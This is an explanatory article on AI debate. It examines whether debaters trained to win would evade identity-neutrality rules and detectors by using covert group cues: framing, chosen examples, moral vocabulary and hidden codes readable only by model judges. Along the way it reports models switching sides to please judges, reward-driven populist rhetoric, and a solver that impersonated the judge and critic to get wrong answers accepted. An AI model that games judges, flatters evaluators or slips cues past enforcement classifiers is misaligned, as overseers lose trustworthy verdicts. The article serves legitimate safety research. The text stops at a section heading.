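# Covert group signals in AI debate: can debaters trained to win get around identity-neutrality rules?

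## AI debate, identity-neutrality rules and the four ways to signal a group

AI debate is a method for training and supervising artificial intelligence in which two models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. The judge may be a person or a weaker model, and the verdict becomes the debaters' reward in training. Researchers developed the method for questions the judge could not answer alone, because a person may recognise a flaw they would never have found themselves once an opponent points it out.

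Judges have loyalties, though, and a debater might win votes by sounding like a member of the judge's group. An identity-neutrality rule would block the most obvious way of doing this by forbidding debaters to claim, name or appeal to membership of a political or social group. It is still unclear whether debaters trained to win would learn to send the same signal in ways that get past both the rule and the software that enforces it.

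### How debate training works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described debate as a game with five steps. Training adds a sixth.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, which together form a transcript.
4. The judge reads the transcript and decides who won.
5. The verdict becomes the reward. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater gains what the other loses, so each does best by maximising its own chance of winning.
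6. A learning algorithm adjusts the debaters so that moves which won become more likely, and the cycle starts again with another question.

Usually one model plays both debaters (self-play), as in the programs that mastered Go and chess. Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater recommends Bali for a holiday and the other replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The judge had not thought of the passport, but can now take it into account.

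In 2018, debate in natural language was only a proposal. The paper's one machine-learning experiment had programs reveal pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. Arnesen, Rein and Michael later trained a small language model to debate questions about short stories (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). They compared two speeches for the same side of the same question and taught the debater to favour the one that left a judge model more confident in that side.

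Debaters now train by full reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one debater solves a maths problem and the other criticises the solution. A weaker judge model, which does not learn during training, votes eight times. One side earns *r*, its share of the votes, and the other earns 1 − *r*. If six votes go to the solver, for example, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Apart from penalties for length and format, the debaters learn only from this reward.

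### Why questions of value and policy are the hard case

Kenton and colleagues chose maths because every problem has a reference answer. They kept those answers out of the debate training and used them only to check how often the judge was right. City councils face questions without reference answers, such as whether to allow apartment buildings where only single houses are permitted. Economists can estimate how new apartments affect rents and traffic. But a council must also weigh an owner's freedom to build against the neighbours' wish to keep their street as it is, and there is no reference answer for how much each should count.

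*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a call for experiments on human judges, concludes that without a source of truth, nobody can measure whether a debate produced the correct answer. If the judge votes for the apartments, she may have found the case for them stronger, or she may have felt that the debater was her kind of person. Either way, the training record contains one vote and the debater gets the same reward.

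Designers do have such questions in mind. Kenton and colleagues list "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks that most need this kind of oversight. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical work on the rules of debate, starts from the point that many tasks have subjective or fuzzy descriptions. But most of the evidence comes from other kinds of tasks. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used code and logic puzzles and warned against assuming their result transfers to fuzzier domains. Irving and colleagues themselves acknowledged that someone could accept debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions.

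One experiment did use questions without right answers. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates between four language models on 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions. Because they could not compute the judge's accuracy, they measured who won and how another model rated the arguments. In one part of the study, they told a model about a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's earlier answers, then let the model choose a side. The models tended to choose the side that would suit the judge. Choosing a side is different from signalling a group while the position stays fixed, but a short description of the judge was enough to change what these models chose to argue, even though nobody had trained them to win.

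### What the rule forbids and where it can sit

An identity-neutrality rule forbids a debater to write "as a lifelong conservative", "this is the progressive position" or "people like us know better". Each phrase is an identity cue, a feature of an argument that leads the judge to think the debater belongs to a particular group or sides with it. These three are open cues, because they name the group or appeal to it outright. A covert cue names no group, but the group's members tend to recognise it. A rule that bans only certain statements doesn't cover covert cues. To cover them, it would have to ban being recognisable as a group's member or supporter, which is much harder to enforce.

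The closest existing equivalent is a standard of the second kind for a chat assistant. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits that the company rewards during reinforcement learning, including answering so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Anthropic described the same kind of training ahead of the 2026 US midterm elections. However, the assistant is not rewarded for winning an argument before a partisan judge, so its training lacks the incentive that makes the rule hard to keep in debate.

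A designer could put the rule in three places. The easiest is the prompt, but the debaters' other instructions may well conflict with it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instructs debaters to use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric" and makes winning their primary objective. Anthropic puts even-handedness into Claude's standing instructions but calls this "not a foolproof method". Reward during training can also override a prompt. Kenton and colleagues gave some models misaligned instructions and found that training still made them more accurate. The same effect could weaken an instruction that the designers wanted to keep.

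The rule can also sit in the reward, as a penalty. The debater's total then becomes

*R* = *r* − λ*d*

where *r* is the reward from the judge, *d* is the score from a detector (an automated classifier that flags suspected identity cues) and λ sets how much a flag costs. Kenton and colleagues enforced a word limit in roughly this way, with an instruction in the prompt and a penalty that grew with the excess. But a program can count words exactly, whereas *d* is only a guess about how a reader will take a phrase. Any cue that raises *r* and leaves *d* at zero costs the debater nothing.

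The third place is a filter between debater and judge. A detector can block a speech, or another model can restate the argument before the judge reads it (rewriting). *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proposed anonymising responses, a simple related method, in groups of models that discuss a question to reach a joint answer. "Identity" there means which model wrote a response, so a designer can remove the author's label without changing the argument. Group identity may be harder to separate from the argument. If some of it survives the filter and sways the judge, the debater that wrote it is still rewarded.

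### Four channels for a covert signal

A debater can argue for the apartments by appealing to property rights or to inclusion. To many Americans, the first argument sounds conservative or libertarian and the second progressive, although both support the same policy. This difference can appear in the text in four ways.

Framing determines what the question is about. One debater writes, "The city should stop telling owners what they may build on their own land." Another writes, "The city should stop shutting families out of its best neighbourhoods." Both are calling for the repeal of the same building ban, but the first presents owners as the people it harms and the second presents families.

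The choice of examples can also signal a group, even when the stated argument is the same. A debater may describe a retired electrician who wants to replace his house with four flats and live in one of them, or a nursing aide who takes two buses to a district where she cannot afford to rent. Both stories could be true, so an opponent who checks facts would find nothing to refute and could object only to the choice of example.

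Moral vocabulary consists of words that mark something as right or wrong. A debater could argue a case using words like "overreach", "earned" and "liberty", or using words like "exclusion", "fairness" and "harm". *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* cites an argument by Graham and colleagues that political views differ because people give different weights to the same basic moral considerations. If that is right, a judge can infer a debater's apparent weights from its moral vocabulary and compare them with her own.

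The last channel, hidden code, is a pattern that carries information only to a reader who shares the key, whereas the other channels need just ordinary familiarity with politics. A debater might list its reasons in alphabetical order to signal one group and in reverse order to signal the other. A human judge would not notice the pattern, so it could not sway her. It could matter with a model judge that already responded to it, perhaps because the judge and the debater came from the same model family.

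Covert cues also carry legitimate content. Owners' rights over their land are a reason to allow apartments, and a judge may find that reason good whatever party the debater seems to belong to. Because the same words can give a reason and signal a group, a ban on covert cues is harder to write than a ban on party names.

### How reward can select a habit that nobody intended

A debater need not plan any of this, or have any idea of what a conservative is. Optimization pressure, the push that repeated reward gives towards whatever raises the chance of winning, can be enough. The training target of Arnesen and colleagues makes the mechanism easy to see. For two speeches *y*₀ and *y*₁ on the same side, the target probability of preferring the first is

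*P*(*y*₀ ≻ *y*₁) = σ(γ*r*(*y*₀) − γ*r*(*y*₁))

Here *r* is the judge's expected confidence in the debater's side after the speech, γ is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose both speeches favour the apartments, one arguing from property and the other from inclusion, and the judge ends up 60% confident after the first and 55% after the second. The target then leans towards the property speech. The formula does not include the reason for the judge's higher confidence.

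Small advantages can compound over training. For example, a debater might start by using the property framing half the time, winning 55% of debates with it and 50% without. If each round of training multiplies the odds of using the framing by the ratio of the two win rates, 1.1, the odds will be nearly ten to one after 24 rounds. Real algorithms don't follow such a simple rule, and the advantage exists only if the judges lean one way or the debater can tell which kind of judge it has. If the judges are evenly split and the debater can't tell them apart, the framing's gains with one half may be offset by losses with the other.

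This worry is almost as old as AI debate. Irving and colleagues thought the best debating strategy would probably include trying to influence belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They added that this would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives an example closer to covert cues, in which a system learns to put policy arguments in coded racial language because they then sound more convincing. The paper distinguishes such misleading behaviour from intentional deception, because a system that learns from human judgments might have no notion of truth apart from what people reward.

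The underlying problem is Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. A judge's verdict may be a fair measure of an argument until models are trained to win it. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model to convince the judge with no opponent present, its reward kept rising while its answers became less accurate. This is judge hacking, in which the model wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. It was detectable because the questions had an answer key. A debate about zoning has no answer key, so we would see only the rising reward and could mistake it for improvement.

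### No direct test so far

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained debaters under an identity-neutrality rule to argue before judges with known group identities. Related studies each lack some part of this setup.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views on COVID-19, to judge debates between AI systems. The debates were about factual claims with known answers, and the debaters were only prompted, not trained to win.

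*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) came nearer to testing style alone. The researchers took debates about detective stories and regenerated one side's speeches with a rhetorical technique, such as needless jargon or a logical fallacy, while leaving the underlying evidence largely fixed. None of the techniques signalled a group. Across 369 human judges, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and pushed none the other way. The 8.6-point shift therefore measures the effect of style selected for its influence on judges, so it is a poor estimate for ordinary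 rhetoric but a fairly good one for debaters trained to win.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports experiments that vary a user's political orientation separately from the position the user defends, and measure how receptive a language model is to the user. Any test of an identity-neutrality rule would have to separate the two as well, because otherwise it couldn't distinguish a judge's liking for the group from agreement with the policy. In these experiments, though, the model is a conversation partner, and its reactions aren't used for training.

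## The case that training to win will produce covert cues

The argument for expecting covert cues has three premises. First, language models already adjust what they argue to the judge they expect. Second, training reinforces whatever wins votes, even behaviour nobody asked for. Third, a rule that removes open cues leaves covert ones as the best remaining way to win a group's votes. If these hold, a debater trained under an identity-neutrality rule should come to use covert cues. The evidence on the first two premises comes from experiments with language models. The evidence on the third comes from mathematical models of human communication and an experiment in which people chose tweets to share.

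### Models change sides to suit the judge

The best evidence that debaters adapt to the judge comes from Carro and colleagues' debates on moral dilemmas. To establish what each model believed before the debates, the researchers collected 300 subjective questions, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Each model answered every question five times and then answered a paraphrase of it. The researchers took the most common answer as the model's belief and dropped every question on which any model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145 questions for the debates.

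They then told the model about a judge who would probably disagree with it and asked the model to pick a side, with the aim of winning. For example, one model put duty ahead of retribution, so its judge was a vindictive person who favored vigilante justice. For comparison, they also asked the question without describing the judge.

All four debaters (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) rarely abandoned their earlier answer when the prompt didn't describe the judge, but did so much more often when it did. The difference was statistically significant (*p* < 0.0001) under McNemar's test, which compares two yes-or-no outcomes on the same items. The researchers found the same in consultancy, a format in which one model argues alone and the judge asks it questions. Having an opponent had no consistent effect, since Claude and Gemini switched answers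 more often in consultancy while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

These models had a reason to switch sides, since the prompt told them to win and let them choose. In most debate training, the designers assign the sides, so a debater can suit the judge only through how it argues, including its framing, examples and moral vocabulary. The idea that debaters would adapt this way is an inference, because Carro and colleagues measured which side the models chose, who won and how good the arguments were, but not whether a model's vocabulary changed with the judge. A taste for vigilante justice is also a character trait, and a model that adapts to it might not adapt to a judge's party.

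The judge in this experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also never played the person described to the debaters, and was instructed to stay analytical and objective. Training to win would reinforce adapting to the judge only if it helps debaters win. The results can't show whether it does, because the debaters were adapting to someone who wasn't judging them.

One result seems to count against this argument. Carro and colleagues gave each of four models two chess-style Elo ratings, one for debates in which it argued for its own belief and one for debates in which it argued against it. All four rated higher when they argued for what they believed. If conviction wins debates, training might teach models to stick to their beliefs instead of flattering the judge. But a debater that can't choose its side can't gain much from this, because half the time it has to win votes for something it doesn't believe.

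The result has another possible explanation. Haiku tended to pick the same position on a question whichever model was defending it. In debates where both sides spoke at once, it did so 84.5% of the time on average, and Carro and colleagues concluded that its own beliefs probably played a substantial role. Some positions may have been easier to defend, but Haiku may also share many moral views with the debaters, since companies train their chat models in similar ways. If it does, a debater arguing for its own belief was usually arguing for Haiku's belief too, and won because Haiku already agreed.

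Zahraei, Wang and colleagues found a bias of this kind in models that rate persuasive arguments (*Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*). The models scored a bare assertion that matched their training higher than a well-made argument against it, even when told to rate only the rhetoric. Another of Carro and colleagues' results fits this explanation, because the debaters were winning with arguments that a different model, GPT-5-chat, rated as weaker. When it compared individual arguments, it rated the ones that went against the debater's own belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

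If agreement explains the wins, the result on balance supports the case for covert cues. A judge who rewards agreement gives debaters a reason to sound as if they agree with her, though these debates tested only agreement on the position itself.

### Reward strengthens rhetoric that nobody asked for

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win simulated elections. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and biographies of US congressional candidates.

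1. The model reads a biography and writes two short campaign speeches for the candidate, reasoning privately before each one.
2. Twenty simulated voters read both speeches, write down their thoughts and vote. GPT-4o-mini plays all of them, using a different description for each.
3. The speech with more votes becomes a training example, together with the reasoning behind it. The researchers discard the other speech.
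4. After one pass through 1,024 candidates, the trained model competes with the original model on 1,024 new candidates.

El and Zou tried two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning makes the winning speech more likely. It minimises

*L*₁ = −E[log π(*m*\* | *a*)]

where *a* is the biography, *m*\* is the winning speech with its reasoning, π is the probability that the model assigns to it, and E is the average over the training examples. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each voter thought:

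*L*₂ = *L*₁ − E[Σ log π(*tᵢ* | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂)]

Here *tᵢ* is voter *i*'s written reaction to the two speeches, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and the sum runs over all twenty voters. Rejection fine-tuning teaches the model which speech won, and text feedback also teaches it what the voters liked about that speech. This could matter for debate, because many judges explain their verdicts. In direct contests with rejection fine-tuning, text feedback's win rate was 0.68 percentage points above an even split for Qwen and 1.64 for Llama, so the voters' comments seem to have helped a little.

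Both methods increased vote share and made populist language more common. The paper's abstract reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but the first figure comes from Llama with text feedback and the second from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. The table below pairs each gain in vote share with the rise in populist rhetoric from the same training run. It includes a second set of runs, in which El and Zou replaced the voters' life stories with demographic profiles.

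| Voters | Model | Training method | Vote share above 50% (points) | Relative rise in populist speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life stories | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 2.41 | 12.5% |
| Life stories | Qwen | Text feedback | 3.04 | 11.9% |
| Life stories | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 4.16 | 6.2% |
| Life stories | Llama | Text feedback | 4.87 | 8.5% |
| Demographic profiles | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 3.99 | 24.5% |
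| Demographic profiles | Qwen | Text feedback | 4.90 | 21.7% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 5.50 | 14.3% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama | Text feedback | 7.10 | 16.8% |

The last column shows relative increases, which look larger than the absolute ones. With life-story voters, rejection fine-tuning raised the share of Qwen's speeches containing populist language from 26.69% to 30.01%, or about three more speeches in every hundred. Text feedback raised Llama's share from 23.02% to 24.97%, or about two more in every hundred.

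Still, populist language rose in all eight runs, which made it a more consistent side effect of training to win than invented numbers, the other harm that El and Zou tracked in the election task. Models trained with life-story voters invented numbers more often, although the prompt told them to stay faithful to the biography. Models trained with demographic voters showed no change on average.

It is less clear that the populist language won the votes. In every matching pair of runs, Llama gained more votes than Qwen, but its populism rose less. El and Zou show that votes and populism rose together, but they didn't test whether the winning speeches would still win without the populist phrases. The phrases might have won the votes, or they might have appeared alongside something else the voters liked, such as a more energetic style.

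Populism is also only a rough proxy for an identity cue. El and Zou had GPT-4o check each speech for "charged populist language" such as "take back" or "the system is broken". People agreed with 18 of the 20 decisions they checked, so GPT-4o seems to have identified populist language as intended. But politicians on the left and the right both say that the system is broken, so a voter can't tell from the phrase which party the candidate belongs to. A speech that mentioned the candidate's church or trade union could clearly signal a group without counting as populist.

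Some of the rise consisted of open cues. In the paper's example, the untrained model called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution". After training, it described the candidate as standing against "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". An identity-neutrality rule would probably forbid the second phrase, since it appeals to one political camp by naming the other. El and Zou had no such rule, so training didn't push their models towards subtler cues.

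The simulated voters are a bigger problem for the analogy. Some were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. The demographic voters had an age, sex, income, education level and urban or rural home. None of these profiles listed a party. A speech also had to win over most of a mixed group of twenty, which favours language with broad appeal, and El and Zou suggest that populist language has that appeal. A covert cue, by contrast, is useful because it appeals to one group and goes unnoticed by the others.

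The election task is good evidence that reward can quickly strengthen a kind of rhetoric that nobody requested, but weak evidence that the rhetoric would signal a group. Testing that would require giving the voters party loyalties and checking whether the speeches came to match them.

We also don't know whether the effect on simulated voters would carry over to people. El and Zou tested human readers only on sales pitches, where participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 56.2% of 925 choices. That is close to the model's result with simulated customers, but choosing a product such as a phone case is not much like choosing a candidate. El and Zou also raise the possibility that simulated audiences prefer text that resembles their own style. If model judges do the same, a debater could win votes by matching the judge's style in ways unrelated to politics.

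### Why a ban on open cues could favour covert ones

People often speak to audiences that include both allies and opponents. *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks* (van der Does, Galesic and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of George W. Bush, who used to mention that he disagreed with the Dred Scott decision, the 1857 US Supreme Court ruling that upheld slavery. Hardly anyone could object to that. But many evangelical conservatives saw a parallel with *Roe v. Wade*, the decision that protected abortion, and took the remark as a promise to overturn it. An open promise would have reached the same voters but angered many others.

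Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath (2018), in *Evolution of Cooperation via Covert Signaling*, a draft of their theory, worked out when it pays to signal this way. In their model, people send a signal about what they are like and later need a partner for some task. Sometimes they can choose the partner. In the forced-choice case, they have to work with whoever happens to be there. Five of the model's seven parameters matter in this case:

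- *s* is the probability that a random partner is similar to the signaller.
- *r* is the probability that a receiver notices an open signal.
- γ is the reliability of a covert signal compared with an open one, so a similar receiver notices it with probability γ*r*.
- α is the extra payoff from working with a similar partner.
- β is the further payoff if that partner also likes the signaller.

Open and covert signals both make similar receivers like the signaller. Dissimilar receivers dislike the signaller after an open signal, but they never notice a covert one, so they stay neutral. A partner who dislikes the signaller brings a payoff of 0. A neutral partner brings 1 if dissimilar and 1 + α if similar. A similar partner who likes the signaller brings 1 + α + β.

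When the partner is random, the average payoff from an open signal is

*W*(open) = *s*(1 + α) + *sr*β + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)

The first term is what similar partners bring in any case. The second is the bonus from those who noticed the signal and liked it. The third comes from dissimilar partners who missed the signal and so took no offence. For a covert signal, fewer similar partners notice, but no dissimilar partner takes offence:

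*W*(covert) = *s*(1 + α) + *s*γ*r*β + (1 − *s*)

Subtracting the first payoff from the second gives

*W*(covert) − *W*(open) = *r*(1 − *s*) − *sr*β(1 − γ)

The covert signal wins when this difference is positive. Dividing by *rs* gives the condition

(1 − *s*)/*s* > β(1 − γ)

The left side is the odds of getting a dissimilar partner, and the right side is the bonus the signaller loses because some similar partners miss the hint. The payoff α drops out because similar partners provide it whichever signal they receive, and *r* drops out because it multiplies both the gain and the loss.

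Suppose that β = 1.5 and γ = 0.5, so similar partners miss half of the covert signals they would have noticed if the signals were open. The right side is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If half the population is similar (*s* = 0.5), the left side is 1 and the covert signal does better. If four in five people are similar (*s* = 0.8), the left side is 0.25 and the open signal does better. The two signals do equally well when about 57% of people are similar.

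A debater can't choose its judge, so the forced-choice case fits debate best. But the model applies to debate only by analogy, because Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath described partners who both benefit from a shared task, while a judge only votes. We have to read *s* as the share of judges who belong to the group, and liking or disliking as a higher or lower chance of getting the vote.

The condition above compares covert signals with open ones. If an identity-neutrality rule works, it removes the open cues, so the debater has to choose between a covert cue and no cue. The draft's appendix gives the payoff for sending no signal as 1 + *s*α. The covert payoff is higher by *s*γ*r*β, which is positive if anyone ever recognizes the cue.

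In the example with *s* = 0.8, let *r* = 1 and α = 0 for simplicity. An open signal then earns 2.0, a covert one 1.6 and silence 1.0. Without a rule, the debater would use open cues. If a rule banned them, the debater would switch to covert cues, which still earn 0.6 more than silence. This would be displacement, a shift from a forbidden cue to another that serves the same purpose without being caught. A rule could therefore create covert signalling among debaters that would otherwise have named the group openly.

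This conclusion assumes that outsiders never notice a covert signal. Under that assumption, covert signals have no downside, so they work better than silence. The draft acknowledges that if outsiders sometimes notice them, silence could be the better choice.

The published version, *The Evolution of Covert Signaling* (2018), keeps that assumption but uses a different model, and the condition with β and γ no longer appears. What matters instead is how people treat someone who has given no signal they can recognise. Some people stay neutral, while others dislike anyone they don't know to be similar. If *R* is the share of people who notice an open signal and *r* is now the share of similar people who notice a covert one, covert signals win under forced choice as long as the share of people who dislike by default is below

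(1 − *s*)/(1 − *sr*/*R*)

Suppose covert signals are half as likely to be noticed as open ones. If half the population is similar, covert signals do better than open ones as long as fewer than two thirds of people are hostile by default. If four in five are similar, that threshold drops to one third.

Hostile judges of this kind would make covert cues less attractive than open ones, but they wouldn't help the rule work. A judge who distrusts anyone who doesn't sound like an ally will also distrust a debater who gives no cue. With open cues banned, the debater could reassure her only with a covert one.

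### What changes when outsiders notice

Van der Does and colleagues, including Smaldino, tested the theory with real political tweets from before the 2020 US presidential election. They asked people inside and outside the political group of each tweet's author to guess the author's politics and say how they felt about the tweet. Tweets that drew very different responses from the two groups counted as more covert. In the main experiment, 481 politically engaged Americans chose tweets to share with an audience of ten. They earned one cent for each like and lost either half a cent or one cent for each dislike.

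Participants behaved roughly as the theory predicts. They shared an average of 0.73 more covert tweets (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.99) when the audience contained nine members of the other political side instead of one. The pattern did not hold when the outsiders came from a more moderate or more radical wing of the participant's own side. People seem to hide their loyalties from opponents, but perhaps only when the disagreement is large.

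The experiment also showed that outsiders pick up some covert signals. They disliked covert tweets less often than open ones, but they still disliked them. From these reactions, the researchers estimated that an audience member picks up an open signal with probability *R* = 0.8. For covert signals, they estimated *r*ᵢ = 0.6 for members of the group and *r*ₒ = 0.5 for outsiders. Earlier models had assumed that *r*ₒ was zero.

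Their payoff formulas let us redo the comparison with silence. If *n* is the size of the audience, *d* is the share of outsiders, *b* is the value of a like and *c* is the cost of a dislike, the gains over saying nothing are

open: *nR*[(1 − *d*)*b* − *dc*]

covert: *n*[*r*ᵢ(1 − *d*)*b* − *r*ₒ*dc*]

In a debate, losing a vote hurts about as much as winning one helps, so it is natural to set *b* and *c* both to 1. With an audience of ten, the estimates from the tweets give these results:

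| Share of outsiders | Open cue | Covert cue | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.2 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 60% | −1.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

When outsiders make up 30% of the judges, open cues do best. A ban would push the debater to covert cues, which keep 84% of the advantage. When the judges are evenly split, an open cue gains as many votes as it loses, but a covert cue gains a few more than it loses because allies notice it slightly more often than outsiders do. A debater facing a balanced panel might therefore learn covert cues even if it would never have learned open ones.

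Silence is the best strategy when outsiders make up 60% of the audience, so a person with a fixed political identity might then have no reason to signal it. A debater has no such identity, and if there are only two groups, it could learn to signal membership in the larger one. Outsiders would then never be the majority, and a covert cue would beat silence whenever group members were more likely than outsiders to notice it.

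There are good reasons not to take these numbers literally. Someone may dislike a tweet because of the opinion in it, whatever they think of its author. In the debate about apartments, the position is already fixed, so a cue might move fewer votes. The participants also knew who was in their audience, while a debater would have to learn this from its rewards. A detector that penalised some covert cues would also change the payoffs.

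A debater also has to produce a cue before reward can strengthen it. This shouldn't be a problem for framing, examples or moral vocabulary. Models learn from text written by people of all political views, so some of their speeches will sound more conservative or more progressive by chance. Hidden code doesn't arise this way, and using it brings no extra reward from human judges, who can't read it.

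## The case that an opponent keeps covert cues in check

In El and Zou's simulated elections, nobody could reply to the campaign speeches. In a debate, an opponent reads every speech and loses any votes that a covert cue wins. People who trust debate to keep such cues in check expect the opponent to recognise the cue in context and turn the judge against it, which a fixed rule can't do.

### Why honest argument might win in the long run

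The case rests on the zero-sum reward. If one debater gains votes by sounding conservative, training strengthens whatever helps the other win them back, such as telling the judge what the first one is doing.

Irving and colleagues framed this hope in terms of Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, they hoped, then in every equilibrium of debate both sides would try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. For covert cues, the condition is easy to write down. Two equally able debaters who both argue honestly should each win half the time, so honest argument on both sides is an equilibrium if

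*W*(cue, honest) ≤ 1/2

for every possible cue, where *W* is the chance that a debater using the cue beats an honest opponent. An honest debater doesn't have to crush every trick. It only has to make sure that none of them wins more often than it loses.

Self-play should help maintain this balance, because the opponent improves along with the debater. Arnesen and colleagues explicitly stated the underlying assumption that debates between more skilled models should give more accurate verdicts as long as skill at refuting keeps pace with skill at arguing. Irving and colleagues also proposed instructing the judge to punish misleading behaviour that the other side has exposed, even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered. That would give the opponent a reason to look for tricks as well as errors.

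Irving and colleagues' best illustration is a game in which two players who can see a photograph debate whether it shows a cat or a dog, before a judge who can't see it. One player truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar says that the green is a blade of grass beside a dog. The honest player answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie has to fit the surrounding facts, and the liar eventually runs out of explanations. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie when they played the game, but they didn't run a formal experiment.

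### A cue can mislead without being false

A covert cue doesn't create this problem for the debater that uses it. The story of the nursing aide could be true, so questioning it might not expose a contradiction. The claim about lies therefore doesn't automatically apply to cues.

Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits gives some reason for optimism, because it also involved misleading a judge without lying. The two programs could reveal only real pixels, so the dishonest one had to mislead the judge by choosing which ones to show. When the judge saw six random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When each program chose three of the six, and the dishonest one had to commit to its false answer in advance, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. An opponent can therefore counteract selective evidence, at least when it can present evidence of its own.

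The successful lies in this experiment were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. For example, it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because the programs could reveal only pixels that contained part of the digit, so the honest program couldn't disprove the 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

In much the same way, an identity-neutrality rule could keep an honest debater from countering covert cues. To expose a conservative cue, the opponent has to write something like "this example is meant to appeal to conservatives", which names a political group. A detector that searches for group names would flag this accusation and miss the cue. The designers could make an exception for accusations, but that would give debaters a permitted way to talk about groups.

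Even with permission to speak, the opponent has a harder job than someone refuting a lie, because it must persuade the judge that a true and relevant statement influenced her for the wrong reason. Irving and colleagues noticed a related weakness. When a debater makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, the judge may still believe the emotional one after the opponent shows that the weaker one was misleading.

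### An opponent kept a maths judge reliable

The strongest evidence that an opponent limits a debater's tricks during training comes from Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Alone, the judge could solve about 67% of the problems. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training the judge was supervising a stronger model.

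They compared three kinds of training:

- In the baseline, the solver wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct.
- In debate, a critic replied to the solution before the judge voted. The same model played both roles and learned from both.
- In training with verified rewards, a program compared the solver's answer with the answer key. This served as an approximate ceiling, since no judge could do better than the key.

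At its best point in training, the baseline model solved 72.6% of the problems held back for testing. The model trained by debate solved 74.7% and the one trained with verified rewards solved 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and verified rewards.

The researchers cared more about what happened after the peak. They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

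MCC = (*TP* · *TN* − *FP* · *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

*TP* is the number of correct answers the judge accepted, and *FN* is the number it rejected. *TN* is the number of wrong answers the judge rejected, and *FP* is the number it accepted. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

An invented example shows why this measure detects judge hacking. Suppose 70 out of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.63. If the solver then learns to sound more convincing, and the judge accepts 68 correct and 25 wrong solutions, the solver's reward rises from 75% to 93% while the MCC falls to 0.25.

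In the baseline, the MCC fell steadily during training. In debate, it stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of declining. This stability is important for questions without an answer key, because nobody can tell when to stop training.

The baseline solver learned crude tricks, inserting remarks in which it posed as the judge or the critic. On one counting problem, it gave a wrong answer and surrounded it with comments in which the critic, named "Bob", could find no flaws and the judge found the logic clean. The real judge accepted the answer. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained such impersonations. The real judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

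The solver didn't develop these habits when a real critic was present, although it still took shortcuts. This is the best evidence that an opponent can suppress rhetoric that would otherwise spread. It isn't clear how the suppression worked, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand which tricks debate prevents. A plausible explanation is that the critic could point to a wrong step in the maths, which made the solver's assurances useless. If so, the effect depends on there being such a step.

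The difference in peak accuracy is also less certain than it looks. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher than the baseline's, but they note that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They pooled four debate runs and three baseline runs, and trained with verified rewards only once.

### The critic learned tricks of its own

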